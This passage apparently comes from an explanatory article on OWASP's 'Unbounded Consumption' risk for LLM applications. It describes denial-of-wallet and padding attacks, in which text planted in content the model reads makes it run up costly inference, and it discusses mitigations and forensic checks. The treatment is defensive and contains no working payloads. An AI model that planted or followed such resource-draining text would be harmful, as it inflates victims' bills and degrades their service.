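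OWASP, a security organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers these problems in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry describes applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", meaning too many or too costly requests to the model. It lists consequences including denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model by copying its outputs. It uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing to run up the victim's bill.

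The category was tenth on the 2025 list. A new edition, OWASP (2026), came out on 3 August, and the category appears to be sixth there, judging by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection is still first.

In every consumption scenario in the 2025 text, the attacker sends the requests. Rate limits and user quotas, two of OWASP's recommendations, make sense against such an attacker but do much less against planted text. Timeouts, limits on queued actions, monitoring for unusual resource use and "graceful degradation" (keeping part of a service running under heavy load) apply to both cases.

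There is little public evidence of real attacks. The studies by Kumar and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and the other researchers who developed these methods report experiments, and none documents a criminal using padding to run up a bill. OWASP's 2025 references include a security incident at the software company Sourcegraph, which involved manipulated API limits and a denial-of-service attack. Changing a service's limits is a different method from making each request longer. The 2026 edition draws on thousands of real AI security incidents, but OWASP's announcement doesn't give the number that involved excessive consumption.

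Padding attacks may still have happened. A company could easily attribute a higher bill to heavy use, and it would have little reason to publicise the loss if it did find an attack.

Accidents, such as an agent looping on a hard programming problem, can look like attacks in the logs. To investigate a suspicious request, an operator could run it several times with and without the untrusted text. If the runs without the text consistently used fewer tokens, that would show that the text caused the extra work, but not that anyone intended it. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as finding the same irrelevant puzzle on several unrelated pages.
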